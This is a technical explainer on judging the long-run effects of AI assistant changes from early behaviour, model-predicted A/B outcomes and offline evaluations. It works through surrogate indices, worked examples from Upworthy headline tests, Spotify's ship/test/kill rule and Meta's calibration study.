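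Suppose half of all members have plenty of free time and half are busy. Of those with free time, 90% stay, compared with 70% of busy members, and watching more doesn't change either rate. Under the baseline, all members with free time are heavy viewers and all busy members are light viewers. The candidate starts the next episode automatically, which turns half the busy members into heavy viewers.

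| Out of 200 members | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy early viewers | 100 | 150 |
| Heavy viewers who stay | 90 (90%) | 125 (83%) |
| Light early viewers | 100 | 50 |
| Light viewers who stay | 70 (70%) | 35 (70%) |
| All members who stay | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Retention predicted by the index | 80% | 85% |

Among past members, 90% of heavy viewers stayed, so the index predicts a gain of 5 points where there is none. Heavy viewers under the candidate include many busy people, who are no more likely to stay than before. Which assistant a member had therefore helps to predict retention even after we know how much they watched, which violates surrogacy. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it balances free time between the two groups as a whole but not between the heavy viewers in each group.

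If the service had recorded free time, it could have included it in X and removed the problem. Without it, the estimate can also have the wrong sign. For example, a candidate might greatly increase viewing among people who would never cancel but slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling, so that average viewing would rise while retention fell.

### Learning from many past tests

A company that has run hundreds of randomised tests can use them to separate the effect of viewing from the effect of free time, because each test changed viewing for reasons unrelated to members' free time. If tests that raised viewing by an hour also raised retention by 1 point, that is better evidence of viewing's effect than a comparison of heavy and light viewers. In the free-time example, past tests that got busy people to watch more would have shown no gain in retention. Economists call this an instrumental-variable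 method, with the random assignments as the instruments.

Bibaut and colleagues point out that fitting a line to predict each test's effect on retention from its effect on viewing gives a biased slope when the tests have small effects, as most do. If a treatment group happens to contain more people with free time, its viewing and retention will both be higher, so chance alone makes the two measured effects move together. Suppose an extra hour of viewing adds 1 point to retention, while members who watch an hour more are 2 points more likely to stay. If half the variation in measured viewing effects is due to chance, the fitted slope is about 1.5 points per hour instead of 1, and adding more tests of the same size doesn't reduce the bias.

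Their solution is to split the members of each test into two random halves, A and B. For a single early measurement, the estimated slope is

Σ (viewing effect in A × retention effect in B) / Σ (viewing effect in A × viewing effect in B),

where the sums run over all past tests. The chance errors in A are unrelated to those in B, so they no longer create a false relationship.

In exchange, the company has to assume that the tests affected retention only through the early behaviours it measured, or that other early measurements are good enough stand-ins for any remaining routes. It must also assume that the relationship learned from past tests holds for the new one. A later paper, *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024), allows curved relationships between early behaviour and the outcome. In its main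 example, early behaviour and the unmeasured cause must still add separately to the outcome. This would fail if an extra hour of viewing affected retention more for busy people than for those with free time.

### Using proxies for the unmeasured cause

A company without a large archive of tests might be able to measure free time indirectly. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two imperfect proxies for the unmeasured cause. The first, such as a member's answer to an earlier survey about working hours, must be unaffected by the treatment and by early behaviour. The second must be related to the long-run outcome only through early behaviour, background characteristics and the unmeasured cause. The method uses the past data to look for a function h of S, X and the first proxy whose average matches that of Y at every combination of values of S, X and the second proxy, and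 then uses h in place of f.

Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split a trial in two, hid the long-run outcome in one half and the treatment in the other, and predicted the effect on weekly earnings in the fourth year. Their proxies were whether participants had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their mother tongue.

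| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Surrogate index with the proxies as ordinary background variables | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The new estimate is close to the trial's, but its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the standard index's $7.05. This one result may therefore be partly luck. The method also assumes that the treatment affects the outcome in no other way, so it would not help with an assistant that slowly loses members' trust. A team can't fully check whether its proxies meet the conditions, because the conditions involve something it never measured.

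### Reporting a range instead of a number

A team may prefer not to assume surrogacy. For that case, *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) keeps the randomisation and comparability assumptions and derives the full range of effects that the data allow.

Suppose 100 members of the streaming service's test show the same early behaviour, and half of them have each assistant. Comparability implies that about 80 will stay, but not how the 20 who leave divide between the assistants. Retention is 100% with the candidate and 60% with the baseline if all 20 had the baseline, and the reverse if all 20 had the candidate. The direct effect at this level of early behaviour could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.4. If the same is true at every level, the estimate of +0.04 becomes a range from about −0.36 to +0.44.

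Athey and colleagues had already derived this range for yes/no outcomes, but stated that nothing could be ruled out when the outcome has no upper or lower limit. Fan and colleagues show that some effects can be ruled out even then, because the past data give the outcome's whole distribution for each pattern of early behaviour. The range can still be very wide. Using two-year measurements from a programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to poor households, they found that the effect on household assets after three years could be anywhere from a loss of about $132 to a gain of about $149.

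A team can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strongly the treatment and the outcome are related among people with the same early behaviour. Fan and colleagues measure this strength with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if surrogacy holds. In Pakistan, the estimated effect was not statistically significant at a tau of 0 but became significantly positive at about 0.03, so a small failure of surrogacy would change the conclusion. If the team knows that any effect the candidate has other than through early behaviour can only be helpful, the surrogate index gives the smallest possible effect.

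Comparability is hard to maintain for an untried candidate, however. Suppose all the past members had the baseline. If the candidate also affects retention through lost trust, members of the new test will, on the whole, stay at a different rate from past members with the same early behaviour. Comparability then fails along with surrogacy, and the range may not contain the true effect. The service can still make a simpler check. If the index is right for the baseline, its error is exactly the candidate's average effect on retention that does not pass through early behaviour. With a predicted gain of 0.04, the candidate still improves retention as long as any such harm is smaller than 0.04, so the service can ask whether the harm could plausibly be that large.

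### What companies do now

Most companies use simpler methods than these. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that the short-run effect on the metric the company ultimately cares about, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, is often hard to improve on. They distrusted elaborate indices partly because product teams want to know why a number changed and may not be able to tell from a complex model. Simple measures work less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products and for radical changes, which could well include replacing an assistant's underlying model.

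They also consider confounding like the free-time example common enough to expect in any index learned from ordinary usage data. A 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora showed that methods based on such data often gave biased estimates of long-run effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Confidence intervals around an index can also be far too narrow. Suppose early viewing explains 4% of the variation in retention. The index then varies much less than retention, so the standard error of its effect is only √0.04, or one fifth, as large. With 3,200 members per group, measuring retention directly would give a margin of error of about 2 points, while using the index would give 0.4 points. For the assistant that oversells, the service would report a gain of between 3.6 and 4.4 points when the true effect is a loss of 2 points.

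Teams can also make an index unreliable by optimizing for it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did in the past data.

The most serious difficulty for AI systems is that replacing a policy is usually permanent. GAIN's training and the *Globe*'s discount ended, so their whole effect could have passed through early behaviour. A new assistant is still answering members in the fifth month, and those answers can affect retention in ways that the first two weeks don't reveal. Sigerson and colleagues note that permanent changes violate the classical surrogacy assumption for this reason, and list this as an open challenge.

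The paper's main recommendation is to run at least a few long experiments, because a company can't validate an index without them. The streaming service could keep a random group of members on the old assistant for six months after the launch and compare the measured effect with the predicted one. A few such comparisons can reveal a bad index, but learning a new one from experiments alone takes at least as many long tests as the index has components. The available tests are also a skewed sample, because companies tend to stop tests early when a change is obviously bad. As a result, they have less evidence about how well an index predicts harm than about how well it predicts gains.

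## Upworthy headlines: a language model standing in for readers

A surrogate index still needs real members to try the candidate for two weeks. Some companies hope to skip even this trial by having a language model predict how people would respond. In June 2026, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify examined this idea in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, using a news site's randomised tests of alternative headlines.

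The language model's predictions about headlines stand in for an outcome, as a judge's scores do when a team compares two AI assistants, although headlines are not AI policies. The Arena experiment checked its judge against GPT-5's ratings. The headline tests allow a harder check, because they randomised headlines and measured the effect on what people did.

### Question headlines in the Upworthy archive

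Upworthy was a US media site that tested several previews of every article it published. A preview was usually a headline with an image. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which covers 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015. When someone opened a page, the website picked a preview at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. Visitors clicked on about 1.5% of the 538 million previews shown.

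Randomisation probably failed for part of that time, because a web cache served many visitors the same stored version of a page. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, advise researchers to leave out every test from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, about 22% of the archive.

Persson and colleagues dropped those tests and paired the two most-viewed versions in each remaining test. They kept the 417 pairs in which only one headline was a question. The treatment is the question headline as a whole, including anything else its writer changed. Real readers clicked on it 11.6 fewer times per 10,000 views than on the alternative.

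Some of these pairs may also have had different images, which the model never saw. But Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, found that question headlines also tended to lose in 2,892 pairs with the same image.

### What the model predicted

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini one headline at a time and asked it to estimate the click rate for a typical Facebook user of the period. They asked ten times per headline and averaged the answers. The prompt described a slightly different setting from the tests, which ran on Upworthy's own pages.

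They then calibrated the predictions on other tests in the archive, using a straight line and two methods that can fit curves by combining many decision trees. The table gives the effect of a question headline in clicks per 10,000 views.

| Source | Effect | Share of human effect | Distance from human effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −11.6 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −4.5 | 39% | 2.7 |
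| Linear calibration | −5.6 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −7.9 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −7.2 | 62% | 1.4 |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the tree-based methods close the gap, because the remaining difference is within sampling error. That reading is generous, since the random forest still misses about a third of the effect. Its gap of 3.7 clicks has a standard error of about 3, so the data are compatible with a perfect calibration but also with one that misses four-fifths of the effect.

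The model's predictions may not account for all of the recovery either. The calibrations also used each headline's length, and Jung and An found that longer headlines tended to win. If the question headlines were shorter than the headlines they were tested against, length alone could have recovered part of the effect. A calibration without the model's predictions would show how much they add.

Newer models have not removed the problem. In Jung and An's pairs, the presence of a question mark had a correlation of −0.17 with winning. Its correlation with being picked by Claude Opus 5.5 was only −0.07. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the correlation was +0.08, the wrong sign, before training on earlier click records and −0.17 afterwards. The trained model picked the winner 86% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus. All these pairs had a clear winner, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would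 be lower.

Model predictions can understate or overstate a treatment's effect. Spotify warns of understatement in its summary for practitioners, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing tests and got effects that were systematically too large. A team therefore can't correct raw predictions by multiplying them by a standard factor.

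### Why a single random draw shrinks the calibrated effect

A language model may predict 80 clicks for a headline on one attempt and 130 on the next. Let θ be the average prediction over endless attempts, and let a single draw be S = θ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². If the true relationship is linear and the team fits a line to single draws, the calibrated effect tends towards R times the true effect, where

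R = Var(θ | X) / (Var(θ | X) + σ²).

Suppose half the headlines have a θ of 80 clicks per 10,000 views and half have 120, and readers click at exactly those rates. The variance of θ is 20² = 400. If single draws also vary around θ with a standard deviation of 20, R is 400/(400 + 400) = 0.5.

The line is too flat because extreme draws are partly luck. A draw of 140 usually comes from a headline that really gets 120, so click rates differ less than the draws do. If question headlines truly get 10 fewer clicks, the calibration reports 5 fewer. Averaging K draws divides the noise variance by K:

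| Draws per headline | Noise variance | R | Estimated effect (true effect −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.50 | −5.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.80 | −8.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.91 | −9.1 |

In a simulation with very noisy draws, Persson and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.02 from single draws and 0.28 from averages of 200 draws. The true effect was 0.30. The pattern was less clear in the Upworthy results, where the boosted trees gave about −10 clicks with five draws but −7.2 with ten, so chance mattered at least as much as the extra draws.

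The formula does not explain why the raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect, although Persson and colleagues suggest that it does. Random noise averages out in a simple difference between two groups. With more draws, we could estimate the gap between the model's average predictions more precisely, but the gap would still be too small.

### Checking the calibration on later tests

As with the surrogate index, a calibrated prediction gives the right effect if surrogacy and comparability hold. Past experiments with human outcomes can reveal some failures. If f is the calibration and W shows whether a headline is a question, the average residual in tests that played no part in fitting f should be zero for both kinds of headline:

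E[Y − f(S, X) | W = w] = 0, for w = 0 and w = 1.

A clear departure from zero is evidence that either surrogacy fails or f has the wrong shape. Persson and colleagues call this a falsification test because it can refute the assumption but not confirm it. They fitted each calibration to the earliest 333 question tests and checked it on the last 84, pooling both kinds of headline.

| Calibration | Average residual, clicks per 10,000 views | Distance from zero, in standard errors |
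|---|---|---|
| Linear | +20.0 | 3.8 |
| Random forest | −7.9 | 1.6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | +7.0 | 1.4 |

The linear calibration failed on the overall click rate in the later tests, which it underestimated by 20 clicks per 10,000, or 3.8 standard errors. The tree-based methods passed. The linear calibration's estimate of the effect of question headlines was off by 2.3 standard errors.

Pooling makes the check less useful for a comparison because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If f were 5 clicks too low for questions and 5 too high for other headlines, the pooled residual could be zero while the estimated effect was wrong by 10. The test also has low power. With a standard error of about 5 clicks, an error must reach 14 clicks, more than the whole human effect, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

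### How far limited overlap could mislead

A calibration is also less reliable when new predictions and background variables look unlike those it learned from. Total variation distance, TV, measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. If no outcome is larger than B in size, Persson and colleagues prove that the calibrated effect can change between the old and new data by at most

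2B(TV₀ + TV₁),

where TV₀ is the distance for ordinary headlines and TV₁ the distance for questions.

The distances between the early and late tests were 0.828 and 0.821, which sum to 1.649. With B = 1, the bound is 2 × 1.649 = 3.30. This bound is uninformative, because effects on a click rate lie between −1 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 2. If we also knew that click rates always lay between 0 and 5%, the bound would shrink to 0.05 × 1.649 = 0.082, which is still about 70 times the human effect.

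Persson and colleagues report an error of at most 0.00013. They explain that much of the difference between the periods was a shift in overall click rates, which affected both kinds of headline and cancelled in the comparison. The bound counts such shifts in full, but it leaves out any error the calibrated effect already had in the old data.

### A new kind of treatment

The tree-based calibrations passed when the treatment was a question headline, but their training data contained many other question headlines. Their passing is much weaker evidence that they would pass for a treatment that works in a way no past test involved.

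Suppose the online shop calibrates a model on transcripts from dozens of tests of its text assistant, and every check succeeds. The shop then builds a voice assistant that gives the same answers aloud. The model's predictions stay the same because the transcripts do. But customers can't skim a spoken answer, and many may give up before the end. The earlier checks couldn't have revealed this because none of the tests changed how customers received the answer.

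Persson and colleagues simulated a similar failure, in which a new treatment affected people partly through a route the predictions missed. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 below the true effect of 0.72. For the familiar comparison, it had been 0.12 above the true effect of 0.30, so the direction of the new error could not be inferred from the old one.

Spotify calls Upworthy a near-ideal case, because the treatments are short texts and the outcome is a click. An AI agent is harder to test this way, because the language model has to play a user through a whole conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success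 rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Such errors can favour one agent over another. For example, simulated users who always volunteer their order number would help an agent that fails to ask for it more than one that asks.

### Valid by design or by assumption

Persson and colleagues describe experiments on people as correct "by design" and experiments on model responses as correct "only by assumption". Random assignment identifies the effect of a headline or a voice assistant without a theory of how either works. Calibrated predictions depend on surrogacy and comparability, assumptions that can be checked only with human outcomes under the new treatment. The case for predictions is therefore weakest for unfamiliar ideas, where they would save the most. A calibration can also go out of date when a provider updates the model.

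Experimental designs can fail too, as Upworthy's faulty cache shows, but that fault was visible in the data because some versions received far more views than others. If a calibration fails for a new treatment, the failure may not be visible from the predictions alone.

### Screening ideas and reducing variance

Spotify endorses two uses of model predictions that keep the human experiment. The first is to screen out weak ideas before they take up a live test. A mistaken prediction may discard a good idea, but a bad idea that passes the screen is still tested on real users.

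The evidence that screening works is mixed. Hut and Masoero's simulator matched the direction of the measured effect in 70% of their tests, but always predicting a gain would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulator tended to predict gains. The real results were also so noisy that repeating an experiment would give the same sign only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero therefore don't treat the 70% as clear evidence that the simulator can tell good ideas from bad ones. Models trained on past clicks look more promising. Jung and An's best one picked the top headline in 47% of tests, against 25% by chance. The score also has to match the outcome of interest, since *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* finds that ratings of headline informativeness hardly predicted effects on clicks across 183 Upworthy interventions.

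The other use is to make a live test more precise. Suppose a model predicts each person's outcome from information that predates the test. If the candidate's group happens to contain people with higher predictions, the team can subtract the advantage this gives them:

adjusted effect = (Ȳ_candidate − Ȳ_baseline) − b × (S̄_candidate − S̄_baseline).

The bars denote group averages, and b is the slope of outcomes on predictions within the groups. Random assignment makes the last bracket zero on average, so poor predictions do not bias the result in large samples. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the outcome, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². If they are unrelated to the outcome, b is close to zero and so is the adjustment. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) call this property "do no harm" in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*.

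The gains are modest. In a live test of a search ranking system, a language model's predictions cut the variance by 1.3%, users' own past behaviour cut it by 15.5%, and using both cut it by 16.4%. In a survey experiment with 600 people on how the default option affects the choice of green energy, predictions from GPT-5.4 cut the variance by about 14% and left the estimated effect at 0.25. When Arbour and colleagues instead used the same model's predictions to fill in each person's missing outcome, the estimate was −0.20.

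## Releasing on offline scores alone: evidence from many past experiments

When a company uses a language model's predictions to screen ideas or make a test more precise, the release decision still depends on a live test. A company that has run hundreds of tests might hope to release some changes on their offline scores alone. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Mårten Schultzberg, Spotify, October 2026) works out what such a company would need to know. The evidence has to come from past changes whose effects the company measured both offline and live.

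### When offline effects predict live effects

For the online shop, a change's offline effect is the candidate's judged pass rate minus the baseline's on a fixed set of stored tasks. Its live effect is the average treatment effect on resolved problems, which a large enough A/B test would measure. Trial-level surrogacy means offline effects predict live effects across a class of similar changes. The idea comes from medicine, where a biomarker can correlate with survival across patients without predicting a drug's effect on survival.

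Teams usually validate a judge by checking whether it agrees with people about individual responses or ranks very different models as people do. Neither check shows whether a two-point gain in the judge's score from a prompt edit means more customers will get their problems solved.

Trial-level surrogacy is also separate from surrogacy for individual users, the condition behind the surrogate index. Schultzberg proves that either can hold without the other. Suppose the shop's judge scores answers for thoroughness, and four changes have these effects:

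| Change | Effect on the score | Live gain per point of score | Live effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each test, a customer's outcome depends on the answer's score and not on which assistant wrote it, so surrogacy holds for individuals. But thorough answers help customers in the departments where the shop tested A and C, and irritate them in the other two. A change is equally likely to help or harm, whether it raises the score by one point or two.

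Conversely, surrogacy can fail for individuals even when the offline effect equals the live effect in every test. Suppose each change raises the average score and average customer satisfaction by the same amount, while individual scores and satisfaction vary independently around those averages. In one test, the baseline averages 5 on both measures and the candidate averages 7. Among answers that score 6, average satisfaction is 5 if the baseline wrote them and 7 if the candidate did. Knowing which assistant answered therefore helps predict satisfaction even when the score is known, which surrogacy rules out.

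### The ship/test/kill rule

A team that relies on offline scores can make two mistakes: releasing a change that brings no benefit, and dropping one that would have helped. Let X be the measured offline effect, τ the true live effect and α the largest risk the team accepts. The rule is:

- Ship the change if P(τ ≤ 0 | X) is at most α.
- Kill it if P(τ > 0 | X) is at most α.
- Otherwise, run a live test.

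To calculate these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that the next change comes from the same class as the past ones, and that offline and live effects follow a joint normal distribution. The expected live effect then rises in a straight line with X, and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. If ρ is the correlation between X and τ, the live effect for a given X has

mean μ_τ + ρσ_τ(X − μ_X)/σ_X and standard deviation σ_τ√(1 − ρ²),

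where μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations across the class.

Suppose live effects in the class average zero, and a new candidate's offline effect is two standard deviations above the average. Its expected live effect is 2ρ standard deviations, and the chance that its live effect is positive is Φ(2ρ/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also shows the chance if live effects average half a standard deviation below zero.

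| Correlation | Chance of benefit, average live effect zero | Chance of benefit, average below zero | Offline effect needed for a 90% chance, average zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 54% | 4.1 standard deviations |
| 0.6 | 93% | 81% | 1.7 standard deviations |
| 0.9 | Above 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.6 standard deviations |

With a correlation of 0.3 and a risk limit of 10%, fewer than one candidate in 40,000 would qualify for release without a test. Assuming an average effect of zero may also be too optimistic, since *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result.

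Schultzberg's main example is a support agent with a squared correlation of 0.6 between true offline and live effects. The offline effects average 0.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2, and each measurement has a standard error of 1. The live effects average 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the team accepts at most a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a change helps, it releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points offline and rejects those that lose at least 3.02. It then releases 14% of changes, rejects 6%, and still needs a live test for the other 80%. A change that gains 2 points offline has about an 81% chance of helping, which is below the 90% needed for release.

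A change that scores at the upper threshold has a 10% risk of bringing no benefit, and the risk falls as the score rises. If the model is right, at most 10% of the changes released this way will therefore bring no benefit. In the example, 4.9% do. This share rises toward 10% if engineers keep adjusting a prompt until its score just clears the threshold, because releases then cluster where the risk is highest.

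The bound counts trivial and disastrous losses as equal mistakes, and it covers only one outcome. Spotify reports that it rolls back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures such as crash rates and session length, and that no offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

### Removing sampling noise from past tests

A company has to estimate the correlation from its own records, where both effects contain sampling noise. In the support-agent example, each live test has a standard error of 0.3 points, as large as the standard deviation of the true live effects. The correction subtracts the noise from each variance:

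| | Offline effects | Live effects |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of measured effects | 5.00 | 0.18 |
| Average sampling variance | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Variance of true effects | 4.00 | 0.09 |

If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, they don't change the covariance, which is 0.465. The squared correlation between the measured effects is 0.465²/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Subtracting the error variances raises it to 0.465²/(4 × 0.09) = 0.60, so a company that skipped this step would greatly underestimate the strength of its offline evaluation.

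The noise in a new candidate's offline score still matters, because the team has to base its decision on the measured effect. A more precise evaluation of the candidate can reduce this noise, which more past tests cannot do. Halving the offline standard error lowers the threshold for release from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

The subtraction can also go wrong if a company scores the same conversations that supply its live outcomes, because the errors in the scores and the outcomes may then be correlated. With an error correlation of 0.5, Schultzberg finds that the squared correlation appears to be 0.98 instead of 0.60, and 11.6% of releases bring no benefit despite the 10% limit. The subtraction can also fail when the records leave out changes rejected by an earlier screen. In one example, it removes more variance than the remaining records contain, and a true value of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

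Small archives add further uncertainty. In simulations with a 5% limit on the share of releases that bring no benefit, archives of 100 past changes produced rules that averaged 3.3%, but one archive in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, the share of archives that did so fell to 6%, but few teams have run 400 comparable tests.

### Which past changes belong together

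Adding different kinds of changes to the archive enlarges it, but can create a correlation that is useless for the next decision. Suppose prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 units on average, and model upgrades raise both by 3. Within each kind, offline and live effects each have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Pooling equal numbers of the two kinds gives a squared correlation of 0.81. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between upgrades and edits, which the team already knew about, so the offline score doesn't help them distinguish good edits from bad ones.

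In a less extreme simulation, Schultzberg pooled one class with a squared correlation of 0.72 and another with 0.02. The rule was meant to limit releases that brought no benefit to 5%, but they made up 10.6% of releases from the weak class. The problem is worse when nobody knows that the classes differ. When a fifth of all changes had an undetected weaker link between offline and live effects, 26% of releases brought no benefit, against a limit of 10%.

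*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. Versions that failed fewer offline checks generally had more satisfied customers. The best versions failed about 20 to 25 percentage points less often than the first one and raised a survey measure of satisfaction by 37 points. This pattern may partly reflect pooling versions with very different abilities. The first version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could track deliveries and reissue cards. These gains would probably improve both measures even if the checks could not distinguish between two similar prompts. The team also used the checks to exclude unpromising variants, so it has no live results for those.

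*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from 20 candidates that went through full A/B tests. An offline measure of undesirable suggestions correlated with changes in how many suggestions users dismissed. The paper treats such correlations as hypotheses about particular outcomes, not as proof that offline scores can rank candidates.

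### The 183 headline changes

Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 headline changes, each from a different randomised test in the Upworthy archive. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it described what readers would get. The offline effect was the difference in ratings between two headlines for the same article, and the live effect was the difference in their click rates.

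Both measurements were fairly precise, with true differences accounting for about 93% of the variance in offline effects and 74% in live effects. Even so, the squared correlation after correction was only 0.023. With a 10% limit, a new headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to qualify for release, so all 183 changes needed a live test under the rule.

Releasing nothing is the right decision when the offline score is such a poor predictor, but it is little evidence of how safe the rule is when it does release something. Schultzberg had set aside half of the click data to check the releases, but there were none. The pooled figure could also hide a stronger relationship for some kinds of headline. Schultzberg sorted the changes into ten classes by the text feature that the new headline added or dropped, but each class had only 9 to 27 changes and none showed a clear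 relationship.

The result seems to conflict with *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, in which calibrated predictions came within sampling error of the average effect of question headlines in the same archive. One difference is that the proxy in that paper was the model's prediction of click rates, whereas Schultzberg asked about clarity. A clear headline may get fewer clicks than one that makes the reader curious.

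The more important difference is that the calibration recovered one average over 417 pairs of headlines, while the ship/test/kill rule requires a prediction of the effect of each change. The average effect on real readers was −11.6 clicks per 10,000 views, with a standard error of 2.4, which implies that the measured effects in individual pairs had a standard deviation of about 49 clicks, some of it noise. Predicting −11.6 for every question headline would recover the average perfectly but wouldn't show which ones won. The average is enough for an editor who wants a general policy on question headlines, but an editor choosing between two headlines for tomorrow's article needs the effect of that particular change. Neither paper tests whether calibrated click predictions are good enough for that.

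### A frozen calibration for a conversational assistant

Stronger evidence comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares offline predictions with live results for a conversational assistant. It covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. The changes ranged from new model checkpoints to edited system prompts.

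The offline method has three stages:

1. Each candidate answers the same 4,832 prompts, taken from past conversations.
2. A classifier estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours of each conversation.
3. A formula converts the difference in average scores into a predicted change in engagement, on a three-day scale. It uses four features known before launch, including whether the candidate's model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the control's.

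The method predicts a gain or a loss only if the interval around its estimated effect excludes zero. A prediction is correct if the live effect on engagement over seven days is statistically significant in the same direction. The study therefore tests the direction of the estimated effects, not their size. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of significant live effects that the method predicted correctly.

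The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that began after the team had frozen the formula. The team had also completed every offline evaluation before users saw the candidates.

| Comparisons | Method | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier score alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Frozen calibration | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
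| 35 across tiers | Classifier score alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 across tiers | Frozen calibration | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Classifier score alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Frozen calibration | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The live result was not statistically significant for the other 17 calls made with the frozen calibration. Some of those candidates may have had real effects that were too small for the experiment to detect.

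Almost all of the improvement came from comparisons across tiers, where the classifier had usually predicted the wrong direction. In the previous batch of 90 comparisons from five experiments, the classifier got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons across tiers, and the capability tier alone was enough to correct every one. The calibration was therefore using information about the models that the classifier had not extracted from their answers.

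The calibration added very little within a tier. Over both batches, it made 54 calls and got 25 right, while the classifier alone made 50 and got 23 right. Meta uses the method mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, and most of those comparisons are within a tier. None of the calls was in the wrong direction, which is encouraging, but the live test confirmed fewer than half of them.

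Li and colleagues also compared the method with five other offline evaluators in use at the company, on 157 comparisons from seven experiments. The calibrated method had an F1 of 72.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best of the others. Resampling whole experiments gives a range of 10.7 to 40.3 points for this 25.7-point gap. The results for two of the five other evaluators are approximate because the researchers recovered them from screenshots.

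The study has other limits. The team made its predictions in advance but chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after it knew the outcomes. The 113 comparisons are not independent, since many share a control group and one experiment supplied 36 of them. Weighting the eight experiments equally lowers the F1 from 81.1% to 63.0%. The data include only candidates that reached a live test, so they can't show how many good ideas the method would have screened out. Engagement is also a doubtful goal, since a user may return within six hours because the first answer failed. Li and colleagues recommend using the method to decide which candidates to test first, and they still rely on live experiments to decide what to launch.

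### How base rates inflate accuracy

Some vendors promise an AI that predicts the winner of an A/B test. Its accuracy can look impressive even if it has no skill. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports preregistered experiments by Squoosh, which sells such predictions. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Flash received screenshots of two versions of a web page and voted repeatedly on which had won a real test.

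The tests came from a marketing agency's catalogue, in which the new version had won 257 of the 337 tests with a recorded winner. Someone who always picked the new version would be right 76% of the time without looking at the pages. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance).

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In a final check on 109 tests, the model's votes were unanimous on 33:

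| | New version won | Old version won |
|---|---|---|
| Model picked the new version | 25 | 2 |
| Model picked the old version | 6 | 0 |

The model was right 25 times out of 33, or 75.8%. Always picking the new version would have been right 31 times, or 93.9%. The agreement expected by chance is 78.0%, so κ is (0.758 − 0.780)/(1 − 0.780) = −0.10. The model had no measurable skill on the cases where its confidence seemed highest. Dooskin had planned for about 140 unanimous calls before drawing a firm conclusion, so this result is inconclusive.

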